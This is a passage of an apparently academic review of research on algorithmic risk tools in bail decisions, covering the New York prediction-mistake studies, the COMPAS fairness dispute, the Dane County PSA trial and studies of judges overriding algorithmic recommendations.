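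The problem is smaller for bail than for sentencing, where judges also consider what punishment a crime deserves. New York law confined judges to a narrow question about the defendant's risk, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains remained after accounting for defendants' employment and marital status, which judges might also care about, but they could not check everything a judge might reasonably consider.

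Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a way to test whether any consistent set of priorities could explain a judge's decisions if the judge's predictions were accurate. The test needs fewer assumptions about what judges want because researchers don't have to choose a goal and score judges against it. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied it to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases in the same New York records, at least 5,000 each.

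Suppose, for example, that among defendants of the same race and age group, those a judge released from the highest-risk tenth missed court 50 per cent of the time. The judge also jailed some people from the lowest-risk tenth, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 30 per cent of them would have missed court. A judge who tolerates a 50 per cent risk has no reason to jail people whose risk is 30 per cent or less. Information that only the judge had cannot explain the pattern, because the 50 per cent is the rate among people the judge released after using any such information, and 30 per cent is the highest the rate could have been among those the judge jailed.

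Between 12 and 14 of the 25 judges initially failed the test, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed judges to care about. Running a test 25 times will produce some failures by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, between 5 and 8 judges still failed. The lower figure is the basis for the claim that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. That claim applies to 25 busy judges in one city, and passing the test does not prove that a judge predicts well. When the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64 per cent of the judges failed.

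Judges reacted too little to differences in risk, so they treated the safest and riskiest defendants too much alike. Their largest mistakes always involved the lowest-risk or highest-risk fifth of defendants, and the researchers' test detected no mistakes by any judge when it covered only defendants in the middle. This supports the design of Morin-Martel's judge assistance system, which would warn judges only about extreme cases.

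The test still relies on an assumption about judges' priorities. If a judge favours married defendants, and married defendants are more likely to miss court, the judge could fail the test without making any mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this. Their study uses the same data as the first one, and Ludwig worked on both, so it is not an independent check. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so today's judges may behave differently.

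Replacing a judge with a statistical rule did not always improve decisions, even when the judge made mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig compared the two under different assumptions about the social cost of jailing someone who would have appeared in court. The rule did better at most of the costs they considered, but for costs from 0.3 to 0.8 on their scale it made no difference or did worse, judged by the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. A judge can make predictable mistakes and still do as well as a rule that uses only the case file. Rambachan and Ludwig see the comparison as a thought exercise, because in practice judges would still make the decisions.

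### Why judges make these mistakes

Judges seem to mispredict partly because they give too much weight to the current charge. In the New York data, they were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and tended to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. But a person arrested for a misdemeanour after missing several court dates may well miss another, and someone accused of a serious crime may have a clean record and intend to appear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that judges overweight the charge because it comes to mind most easily.

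Deliberate caution about felonies cannot fully explain the extra weight judges give the charge. Judges might think a mistake about someone accused of a serious crime would be worse, which would be a priority and not an error. But Rambachan and Ludwig ran a version of their test that allowed judges to have different priorities for felonies, and 8 of the 25 judges still failed after the correction.

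Judges are also inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict judges' decisions, with no information about what defendants went on to do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this model did better at reducing crime than the judges. It reproduces the judges' general habits, including the bad ones, so its advantage must come mostly from consistency. It leaves out whatever made a judge treat two similar defendants differently, and those influences seem to have made decisions worse on average.

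Some of the distraction probably comes from the hearing itself, where a vivid detail such as avoided eye contact can lead judges to neglect base rates. Judges made this mistake in one experiment that used written scenarios, and in other experiments irrelevant numbers and the wording of a question influenced their answers. Studies of real cases also suggest that some judges occasionally commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming more likely to rule one way after a run of rulings the other way.

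Judges may use much less information than they think. They say they consider many factors when setting bail, but an early study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that they relied almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5 per cent of participants made bail decisions, and the records of two British courts showed a similar pattern. These findings do not prove that the decisions were bad, because simple rules can predict surprisingly well. But they weaken the idea that judges usually beat an algorithm by weighing everything about a person.

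The best-known example of judicial error is among the least reliable. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges ruled for prisoners about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session, and that this rate fell almost to zero by the end and jumped back after a food break. Many people concluded that hunger makes judges harsher and that a computer would be fairer. The legal scholar Konstantin Chatziathanasiou argued in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022) that the study should not motivate the use of AI in law.

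The main problem is that the cases were not heard in random order. Earlier critics found that prisoners without lawyers, who rarely win parole, tended to come last before a break. A judge who can see a break coming may also put off cases that look likely to take long, and favourable rulings take longer than refusals. Either would make the last rulings before a break harsher even if hunger had no effect, so Chatziathanasiou's warning seems right.

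### The tools that courts actually use

The New York algorithm shows what might be possible, but courts would be using other tools. The review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73. The lower figure is not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Nine sentencing tools had similar AUCs in the larger studies, from 0.57 to 0.75, but their results were much more erratic in the smaller ones. Few studies check calibration, which matters a great deal to a judge acting on the number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that we cannot yet tell from the research which instruments are most reliable or how well any would work in a new place.

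A tool with a modest AUC may still predict better than judges do, but a court cannot rely on the New York result to show that its tool does. The only field experiment so far, in Dane County, suggests that the PSA does worse than judges, because its recommendations on their own produced more false positives than the judges' own decisions.

Laboratory studies compare people and tools more directly by giving both the same information. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) gave online workers with no legal training short descriptions of real defendants from Florida and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, and the workers' pooled answers about 67 per cent. *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around human psychology, uses this result to question the value of a commercial product with more than 130 undisclosed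 variables. It also describes an alternative, similar to the PSA, that selects a few facts, fits a regression and rounds the weights, deliberately giving up precision to predict better.

This result is less damaging to algorithms than it first appears, because Dressel and Farid told the workers after each answer whether they had been right, so the workers could learn as they went. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) ran similar comparisons without immediate feedback, and people did considerably worse. Real judges work in conditions closer to these. They may learn months later that someone they released missed court, and they never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released.

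These experiments show that an expensive tool may add little to a few simple facts that a judge could read in seconds. But the workers saw only a few tidy facts, all relevant to the risk, while a judge also has police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant in the room. The experiments therefore can't establish whether a judge would predict better than the same tool at a real hearing.

Newer methods may not help much either. Simulations comparing machine learning with older statistical techniques have produced mixed results, and the New York study is one of the more favourable. Machine learning helps most with rich data such as images or speech, which the instruments do not use.

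### What a new arrest measures

Most studies of these tools count new arrests or convictions because they cannot count crimes. The police never learn about many crimes, and whether they catch an offender depends partly on where they are looking.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime. The police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter of those in the second, so the rearrest rates are 10 and 5 per cent. A tool trained on rearrests would give higher scores to people with characteristics common in the first neighbourhood. Those scores would look accurate in a validation study that also used rearrests, and a judge who correctly thought the two groups equally risky would appear to predict worse than the tool.

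Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more confidence in studies of missed court dates, because records of missed dates depend less on policing. This makes the New York study more credible, since its main results use that outcome. But missing a date is fairly mild compared with spending weeks in jail, and the record may not distinguish a defendant who fled the state from one who got the day wrong. The judge would also have to find out why a particular defendant might miss a date, and whether a reminder or a lift to court would prevent it.

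### Unequal errors and the COMPAS dispute

A tool can be more accurate than judges overall and still make mistakes that disadvantage one group more than others. ProPublica accused COMPAS of this kind of bias in 2016, after comparing the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), the overall error rate was similar for Black and white defendants, but the types of error differed. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

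The company that sells COMPAS replied that the tool was fair because a judge could draw about the same conclusion from a score whatever the defendant's race. Among defendants with high scores, similar shares of Black and white people went on to reoffend.

Both sides were right about the numbers. A tool usually cannot meet both standards when one group has a higher rearrest rate than the other. A hypothetical tool with only two labels can illustrate this. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it labels high-risk are arrested again, as are 20 per cent of those it labels low-risk.

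| Group and label | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high risk | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Group A, low risk | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B, high risk | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Group B, low risk | 750 | 150 | 600 |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, so the tool passes the company's test. But of the 600 people in group A with no new arrest, 200 (a third) have the high-risk label, compared with 100 of 700 (one in seven) in group B. Among people with no new arrest, those in group A are therefore more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk. The tool fails ProPublica's test, even though it contains no rule that treats the groups differently.

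A short formula shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group who have a new arrest, *v* the share of people with a high-risk label who have one, and *m* the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labelled low-risk. The people who have both a high-risk label and a new arrest make up *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. Since they are a share *v* of everyone with that label, the people wrongly labelled high-risk must make up *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v* of the group. Dividing by the share who have no new arrest gives:

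chance that a harmless person gets a high-risk label = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or one third. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different values of *p*, the result must differ unless the tool never wrongly labels anyone high-risk. A court could narrow the gap by using a different cut-off for each group, but then the same label would mean different things for different groups, and two people with the same predicted risk could get different labels because of their group.

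Which standard matters more depends partly on a person's role in the case. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, or it will mislead. A defendant who would cause no trouble has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk. If heavier policing has inflated group A's rearrest rate, the tool could pass the company's test and still overstate how much crime people in group A commit.

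Studies of deployed tools mostly use a standard like the company's. A review of 11 studies of pretrial instruments found that they generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the results might have been less reassuring by ProPublica's standard. Leaving a characteristic out of the calculation does not guarantee fairness. For example, a tool that ignores gender can overestimate women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records.

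Judges working alone also make unequal errors. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the random assignment of New York judges to separate differences in defendants' risk from differences in how judges treated them. It found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants arose because judges treated people differently despite the same potential for misconduct. In Rambachan and Ludwig's study, most of the judges who failed the test made their largest mistakes in cases with Black defendants.

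In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, a court using an algorithm's predictions could reduce crime or jailing while also reducing racial disparities, including those affecting Black and Hispanic defendants. The reduction in disparities depends on how the court uses the predictions. The people who design the release rule must choose whether it limits how many Black and Hispanic defendants go to jail, since the same risk estimates can support either kind of rule.

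## What changes when a judge is shown the score: the Dane County trial

Even an accurate algorithm is useless to a court if judges ignore it or follow it at the wrong moments. From 2017 to 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a modern risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in real bail hearings. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier. In Dane County, the PSA changed some bail decisions but had no detectable effect on new arrests, missed court dates or time in jail.

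### How the trial worked

The county's Community Justice Council wanted a validated risk tool but worried that the tool's results might be mixed and sometimes inequitable. The council therefore tested it locally, according to a press release from Dane County CJC (2024).

A clerk numbered each case as it entered the court's system. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer a printout of the PSA scores, the recommendation from the county's decision-making framework, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked staff from printing anything. Nobody could choose a case's number, so assignment was effectively random, and the two groups were similar in age, race, sex, charges and risk scores.

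One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the failure-to-appear score and any missed court dates in the past two years. He then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and then looked at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag and was sceptical of the framework's recommendation, which he suspected came from a debate about community standards. The researchers later measured whether his decisions matched the recommendation, one of the parts of the printout he relied on least.

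Hanson often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with the printout, but they usually received it only minutes before the hearings. He called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. He told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or jail time.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

A simple comparison of new arrests in the two groups would not show whether the score improved Hanson's decisions, because a judge can reduce arrests just by jailing more people. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore combine both kinds of error in one measure, called classification risk:

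*R* = *FN* + *l* × *FP*

*FN* and *FP* are the shares of false negatives and false positives among all cases. A false negative is a release followed by a new arrest, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released. The weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative is *l*. If *l* is 1, *R* is the share of decisions that are wrong. Someone who thinks needless cash bail is twice as bad as a release followed by an arrest would set *l* at 2.

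Because of the selective labels problem, no one can observe *FP*. Suppose a trial has 1,000 defendants in each group, with these results:

| Decision and outcome | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Suppose 800 people in the group without the score would have had no new arrest on a signature bond. The judge gave signature bonds to 600 of them, so the other 200 were false positives, people who got cash bail needlessly. Because assignment to the groups was random, the group with the score should also contain about 800 such people. The judge gave signature bonds to 610 of them, which leaves 190 false positives. If the true number were 700 instead of 800, there would be 100 false positives without the score and 90 with it. The difference is 10 either way, so the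 researchers can calculate it without knowing how many false positives there were.

This works because false positives and true negatives (signature bonds with no new arrest) add up to the same total in both groups, apart from chance differences. If one rises, the other must fall by the same amount. Writing Δ for the change when the judge sees the score:

Δ*R* = Δ*FN* − *l* × Δ*TN*

Court records contain everything on the right-hand side except *l*, which is a value judgement. In the example, *FN* falls by 0.01 and *TN* rises by 0.01. The risk therefore falls by 0.02 if *l* is 1, which means 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, and by 0.03 if *l* is 2.

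The choice of *l* matters more when the two types of error move in opposite directions. If only 590 defendants whose judge saw the score had received a signature bond and had no new arrest, there would be 10 fewer false negatives but 10 more false positives. Showing the score would then make no difference if *l* were 1 and make decisions worse if *l* were 2.

The method also assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this would be false if defendants heard about the recommendation and acted differently as a result. Many probably did hear about it, because Hanson normally mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision, and a staff member often reminded him if he forgot. Hearing a score is unlikely to stop many people from missing court, but the printout could also affect supervision. When a commissioner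 ordered supervision without choosing a level, the county's pretrial office used the framework's level in cases with a printout and its own judgement in the others. The printout could therefore give two people with the same bond different check-in requirements. This probably did not hide a large benefit, but it means the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bail decision as cleanly as the method assumes.

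### What the score changed

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, counting only the first arrest of anyone who appeared more than once. Hanson's decisions differed from the recommendation in roughly 30 per cent of cases, usually because the recommendation was harsher. He agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when he had the printout (standard error 2.0 points), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

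The researchers found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or total mistakes, either overall or for white, non-white, male and female defendants separately.

The counts in Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis of almost the same data show how similar the two groups were.

| Decision and outcome | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
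| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

When *l* is 1, the formula gives about 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 cases with the printout, but a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 9 fewer mistakes to 5.5 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and describe their own estimates as relatively precise. Even so, the trial could easily have missed a reduction of one or two mistakes per 100 cases, so it is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

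Imai and colleagues had found hints that the PSA affected decisions about men and women differently. With the printout, 84 per cent of women got a signature bond, compared with 79 per cent without it. For men, the figures were 72 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. Their analysis suggested that the PSA made Hanson more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards high-risk men, which would widen an existing gap. They found no substantial effect on racial differences. However, the trial included only 400 women. The analysis also had to estimate how each defendant would have behaved under each possible bail decision, which requires assumptions about information the researchers did not have, such as what the lawyers said at the hearing. The later method avoids those assumptions, and it showed no significant change in errors for either sex.

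One result is more favorable to Morin-Martel's argument. In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that the types and amounts of bail varied considerably less when Hanson had the printout. Morin-Martel counts consistency as part of a judge's competence, and defendants have reason to want it too. But Hanson seems to have become more consistent without becoming noticeably more accurate.

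### The judge against the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues knew what the PSA would have recommended in every case, so they could compare the PSA with the judge even though it never set bail on its own in the trial.

Suppose the judge and the recommendation disagree about 300 of 1,000 defendants. In 200 of these cases, the judge gives a signature bond although the recommendation is cash bail, and 50 of these defendants are arrested again. Following the recommendation would remove those 50 false negatives but add 150 false positives. In the other 100 cases, the judge imposes cash bail although the recommendation is a signature bond, so no one knows how these defendants would have behaved with a signature bond.

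In the best case for the recommendation, none of these 100 people would have had a new arrest, and following it would spare them all needless cash bail. It would still produce 50 more false positives than the judge overall, but 50 fewer false negatives. In the worst case, all 100 would have had a new arrest, and it would produce 150 more false positives and 50 more false negatives. The recommendation is harsher on harmless people in both cases, but whether it is worse overall may depend on *l*. In its best case, its total cost per 1,000 defendants minus the judge's is 50*l* − 50, so the judge must be better whenever *l* is above 1.

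The results from the real data were similar. Following the PSA recommendation alone would have produced substantially more false positives than Hanson's decisions did, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. After allowing for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were preferable if a false positive is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio the evidence was inconclusive, and the recommendation was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100. The comparison was inconclusive for white defendants and for women.

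People could reasonably disagree about whether a false positive does that much harm. Defendants at a bail hearing are legally innocent, which is a strong reason to avoid restricting them needlessly. But some false positives in this trial involved only a small cash bail that the defendant could pay, while a false negative could mean anything from a minor citation to a serious assault.

The comparison tests the county's policy as well as the PSA's predictions, since a more lenient framework would have recommended cash bail less often from the same scores. The result therefore does not contradict the New York study, which tested a different algorithm with cut-offs chosen for that study.

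Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open-source language model from 2024. They gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, with substantially more false positives in every group. It is far weaker than today's language models, so this result is poor evidence about what a current model would do. A better model would still have had only the PSA's few inputs and nothing from the hearing.

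### The final results

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used interim data covering about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, and they present their results as an illustration of the method. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), was published earlier but covers the full 30 months of cases, with a two-year follow-up. It measures what happened to defendants and does not use the classification method, but it reaches much the same conclusion.

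The printout moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. The change was clear among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, of whom 58 per cent got a signature bond without the printout and 45 per cent with it. Most of the difference went into cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19 to 30 per cent. Defendants with low scores were generally treated more leniently with the printout, which helps explain why the overall share of signature bonds in the interim data hardly changed.

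These shifts had no measurable effect on outcomes. A new arrest followed in 28 per cent of cases with the printout and 27 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA did no harm. That is a fair summary of the averages, but a defendant who scored 5 was more likely to have to post several hundred dollars in bail when the judge saw the score, and there was no detectable reduction in crime.

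They offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. If this is the reason, the trial was a poor test of Morin-Martel's argument, which requires an accurate algorithm. The result would still be a warning to courts that adopt a tool because it worked elsewhere.

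The other explanation is that the type of bail had little effect on what defendants did. Danser and colleagues estimate that, for only about 5 per cent of defendants, it would affect whether they were arrested again or missed a court date. If so, even perfect predictions would prevent very few arrests or missed dates, although they could still spare harmless people from paying bail or sitting in jail.

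The classification method counts cash bail as correct if the defendant would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if the same arrest would have happened on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only what would happen on a signature bond. If the 5 per cent estimate is right, most of the cash bail decisions they count as correct did not prevent a new arrest.

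The results raise a problem for the idea that using an algorithm shows that judges know their own limits. Hanson believed that the PSA improved his decisions and could have told defendants so in good faith. But he never saw how the same cases would have gone without it, so his experience gave him little basis for that belief. A judge who wants to signal competence accurately needs outside evidence that the tool works in their courtroom.

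### Would the judge have relied on the score more if it were always there?

Hanson saw the score in only half of his cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this could have changed how he responded to it. Judges like to be consistent, so they may be reluctant to rely on a score that is missing from half of their cases.

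In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge who disagrees with a recommendation has some chance of following it anyway. That chance is *b* + *a* × *s*, where *b* is the judge's basic willingness to do so, *s* is the share of cases so far that came with a score, and *a* is how strongly that share affects the chance. Suppose *b* is 0.2, *a* is 0.4, and following every recommendation would add 20 cash bail decisions per 100 cases. If the judge sees scores in half of cases, the chance is 40 per cent and the scores add 8 cash bail decisions; if the judge sees them in every case, the chance is 60 per cent and they add 12. A trial like Dane County's would therefore measure an effect of 8, although the effect would be 12 if the county then used the tool in every case.

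The trial could also exaggerate the effect of using the tool all the time. A judge who can act on only so many high-risk scores might start to ignore them once they appeared in every file.

Raji and Liu simulated these possibilities with the Dane County data. When they changed which simulated judges saw the scores, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women but very little for white men. The model determined how these judges behaved, so the simulation cannot show that Hanson behaved that way. The data also included only 154 non-white women. Still, the simulation shows that the usual checks may not be enough. Imai and colleagues had tested whether the score in one case affected the decision in later cases and found no significant effect. Their test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with scores at one half, so it could not detect an effect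 of that share.

Hanson gave another reason to think the trial understated the PSA's influence. He said that with experience he got better at guessing, at least partly, what the PSA would have shown in cases without a printout. He might also have remembered a repeat defendant's score from an earlier hearing. If he used this knowledge, the score affected decisions in both groups, which would shrink the difference between them.

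These objections mainly concern how much the score changed Hanson's decisions. Even if he would have followed it more often in normal use, he would not necessarily have made fewer mistakes. If the PSA predicted as poorly in Dane County as the final report suggests, relying on it more would probably have achieved little.

Raji and Liu recommend assigning judges as well as cases at random, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. This requires many judges, and Dane County in effect had one. The results might have been different with a commissioner who distrusted the PSA or followed it automatically. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in Utah that also assigned recommendations at random across arrested people. Defendants did not know whether the judge had a recommendation, and the researchers could see all the information the judge had. This should make it easier to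 separate the effect of the PSA from that of everything else in the file, but Raji and Liu's concern still applies if each judge saw recommendations in only some cases.

### Evidence from other courts

Most other studies compare a court before and after it adopted a tool. In Dane County, such a study could easily have attributed the effects of other changes to the PSA. Around the time the county introduced the PSA, it also cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, stopped requiring drug tests for every released defendant and began offering text-message reminders of court dates.

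*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 22 studies covering more than 1.4 million people accused or convicted of a crime. Fourteen studies were about pretrial detention, and the rest were about sentencing or release from custody. More than half concerned adolescents. Only one study assigned people at random, and 17 compared results before and after a court or agency adopted a tool.

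Among the studies with enough data to combine, the odds of detention or another restrictive placement were 37 per cent lower when a tool was used (odds ratio 0.63). If half of all defendants were in custody without a tool, about 39 per cent would be in custody with one. Reoffending was also slightly lower (odds ratio 0.85). These figures suggest that courts could lock up fewer people with no increase in crime.

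But the reviewers rated 13 of the 22 studies at serious risk of bias. Many did not check whether the people assessed with a tool were similar to those assessed without one, and few accounted for the general decline in incarceration in the United States. When Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies at serious risk, neither reduction was statistically significant. This could be partly because fewer studies remained, so it does not prove that the tools had no effect. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence for both reductions as low.

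The foundation that funded the PSA initially reported that reoffending fell soon after Kentucky adopted it. Megan Stevenson later concluded that reoffending had only appeared to fall because of delays in processing cases.

Some patterns in the review are still plausible. In five of the six studies that separated people by risk, low-risk people were less likely to be locked up when officials used a tool, while results for high-risk people were mixed. Results also varied with the starting rate. In one study of juvenile courts, placement rates fell from 46–47 to 31–33 per cent in places that had locked up many young people, but rose from 8 to 21 per cent in a place that had locked up few. An average across courts can therefore hide large effects in opposite directions.

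The evidence on race was especially thin, with only six studies reporting how a tool affected people from racial and ethnic minorities. Restrictive placements for them fell in five of the six, but that narrows disparities only if placements fell by more than they did for white people. In one Oregon county, admissions to detention fell by 57 per cent for Black youths and 41 per cent for white youths after officials adopted a tool they had designed to avoid racial bias. Viljoen and colleagues did not think there was enough research to say whether other tools would have similar results.

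Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded from this review, the Dane County trial and later research that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Laboratory experiments gave similar results. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer from the Dane County result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That seems right for the PSA and similar tools, but the trial did not test an algorithm like the one in the New York study, or a system that warns judges only about extreme cases.

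## When judges overrule the algorithm

A judge who overrides an algorithm's recommendation may know something the algorithm cannot use, such as a threat the defendant made last week, or may be reacting to an irrelevant detail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether overrides made bail decisions better or worse in a large mid-Atlantic city. They estimate that about 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

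### One city, one tool and 62 judges

The city began giving judges risk scores in the mid-2000s, using a tool it had developed and tested on its own defendants. The version in the study, which judges used from 2016 to early 2020, has two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. In about 16 per cent of cases, the defendant scores 6 for new arrests and the judge receives a recommendation to detain. In all other cases, the recommendation is release, usually with a duty to check in by phone or in person.

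Judges receive a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also includes details the algorithm doesn't use, such as a description of the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns raised by a pretrial officer. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing begins. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asks no questions. The study is therefore mostly about how judges use extra written information, and it can't show how much they would learn by listening to the defendant.

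Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. Because the algorithm recommends release far more often, judges made roughly 100 harsh overrides and 85 lenient ones in every 1,000 cases.

### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

A judge might override a recommendation because the city's cut-off seems too strict or too lenient, or because the algorithm seems wrong about who is risky. Only a disagreement about who is risky tests the judge's knowledge. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who disliked the cut-off but agreed with the algorithm's ranking would do exactly as well as the algorithm.

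Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, of whom 136 (17 per cent) miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 800 people with the lowest scores. The judge jailed some of those people, so their outcomes are missing. But this court, like New York's, assigns cases almost at random, so other judges see similar defendants. Suppose that judges who release 80 per cent of these low-scoring people see misconduct in 12 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 13 per cent. If that trend continues, a judge who released all of them would see misconduct in 14 per cent, or 112 of the 800. The algorithm would therefore release as many people as the judge did, with 24 fewer cases of misconduct.

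The researchers did this for 62 judges and 37,855 cases. On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm's (standard error 0.5 points), a relative increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm.

An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people at random. This estimate is one of the study's least certain, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 42 to 97 per cent. The lottery is also harder to beat than it sounds. Releasing defendants at random would give a misconduct rate of about 14.7 per cent, and following the algorithm at the city's own cut-off would reduce that only to 13.8 per cent. When a court releases most people and most of them cause no trouble, even a good ranking can reduce misconduct only slightly, and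 a modest number of bad overrides can cancel that reduction.

Among the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, meaning that they missed court or were arrested. Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could have had a lower misconduct rate by releasing everyone, although the total number of people who committed misconduct would have risen. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and about 132 in every 1,000 defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 147 if all had been released. The city was jailing 170 people per 1,000 to prevent about 15 of them from missing court or being arrested.

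### How solid is the result?

The result depends heavily on extending the line to cover people whom judges jailed. Without that step, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. The researchers also tried a more cautious method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient real judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone else. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. This is reassuring because some judges released everyone with low scores, so the method needed little guesswork about those defendants.

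Luck does not seem to explain the differences between judges either. Each judge's performance in the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

Goals the researchers didn't measure don't seem to explain why judges looked unskilled. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might care more about violence than about missed court dates. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. Judges also don't seem to have sacrificed accuracy for racial fairness, since the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

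### What the better judges do differently

The better judges and the other judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for people with similar records. Experience, gender, race, party and a background as a prosecutor did not predict which judges did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, though 62 judges is a small sample for this kind of comparison.

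Angelova and colleagues looked for the source of the difference by training models to predict each group's decisions from only the facts the algorithm uses. The two models did about equally well, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differ mainly in how they use information the algorithm lacks.

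The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both facts did predict misconduct.

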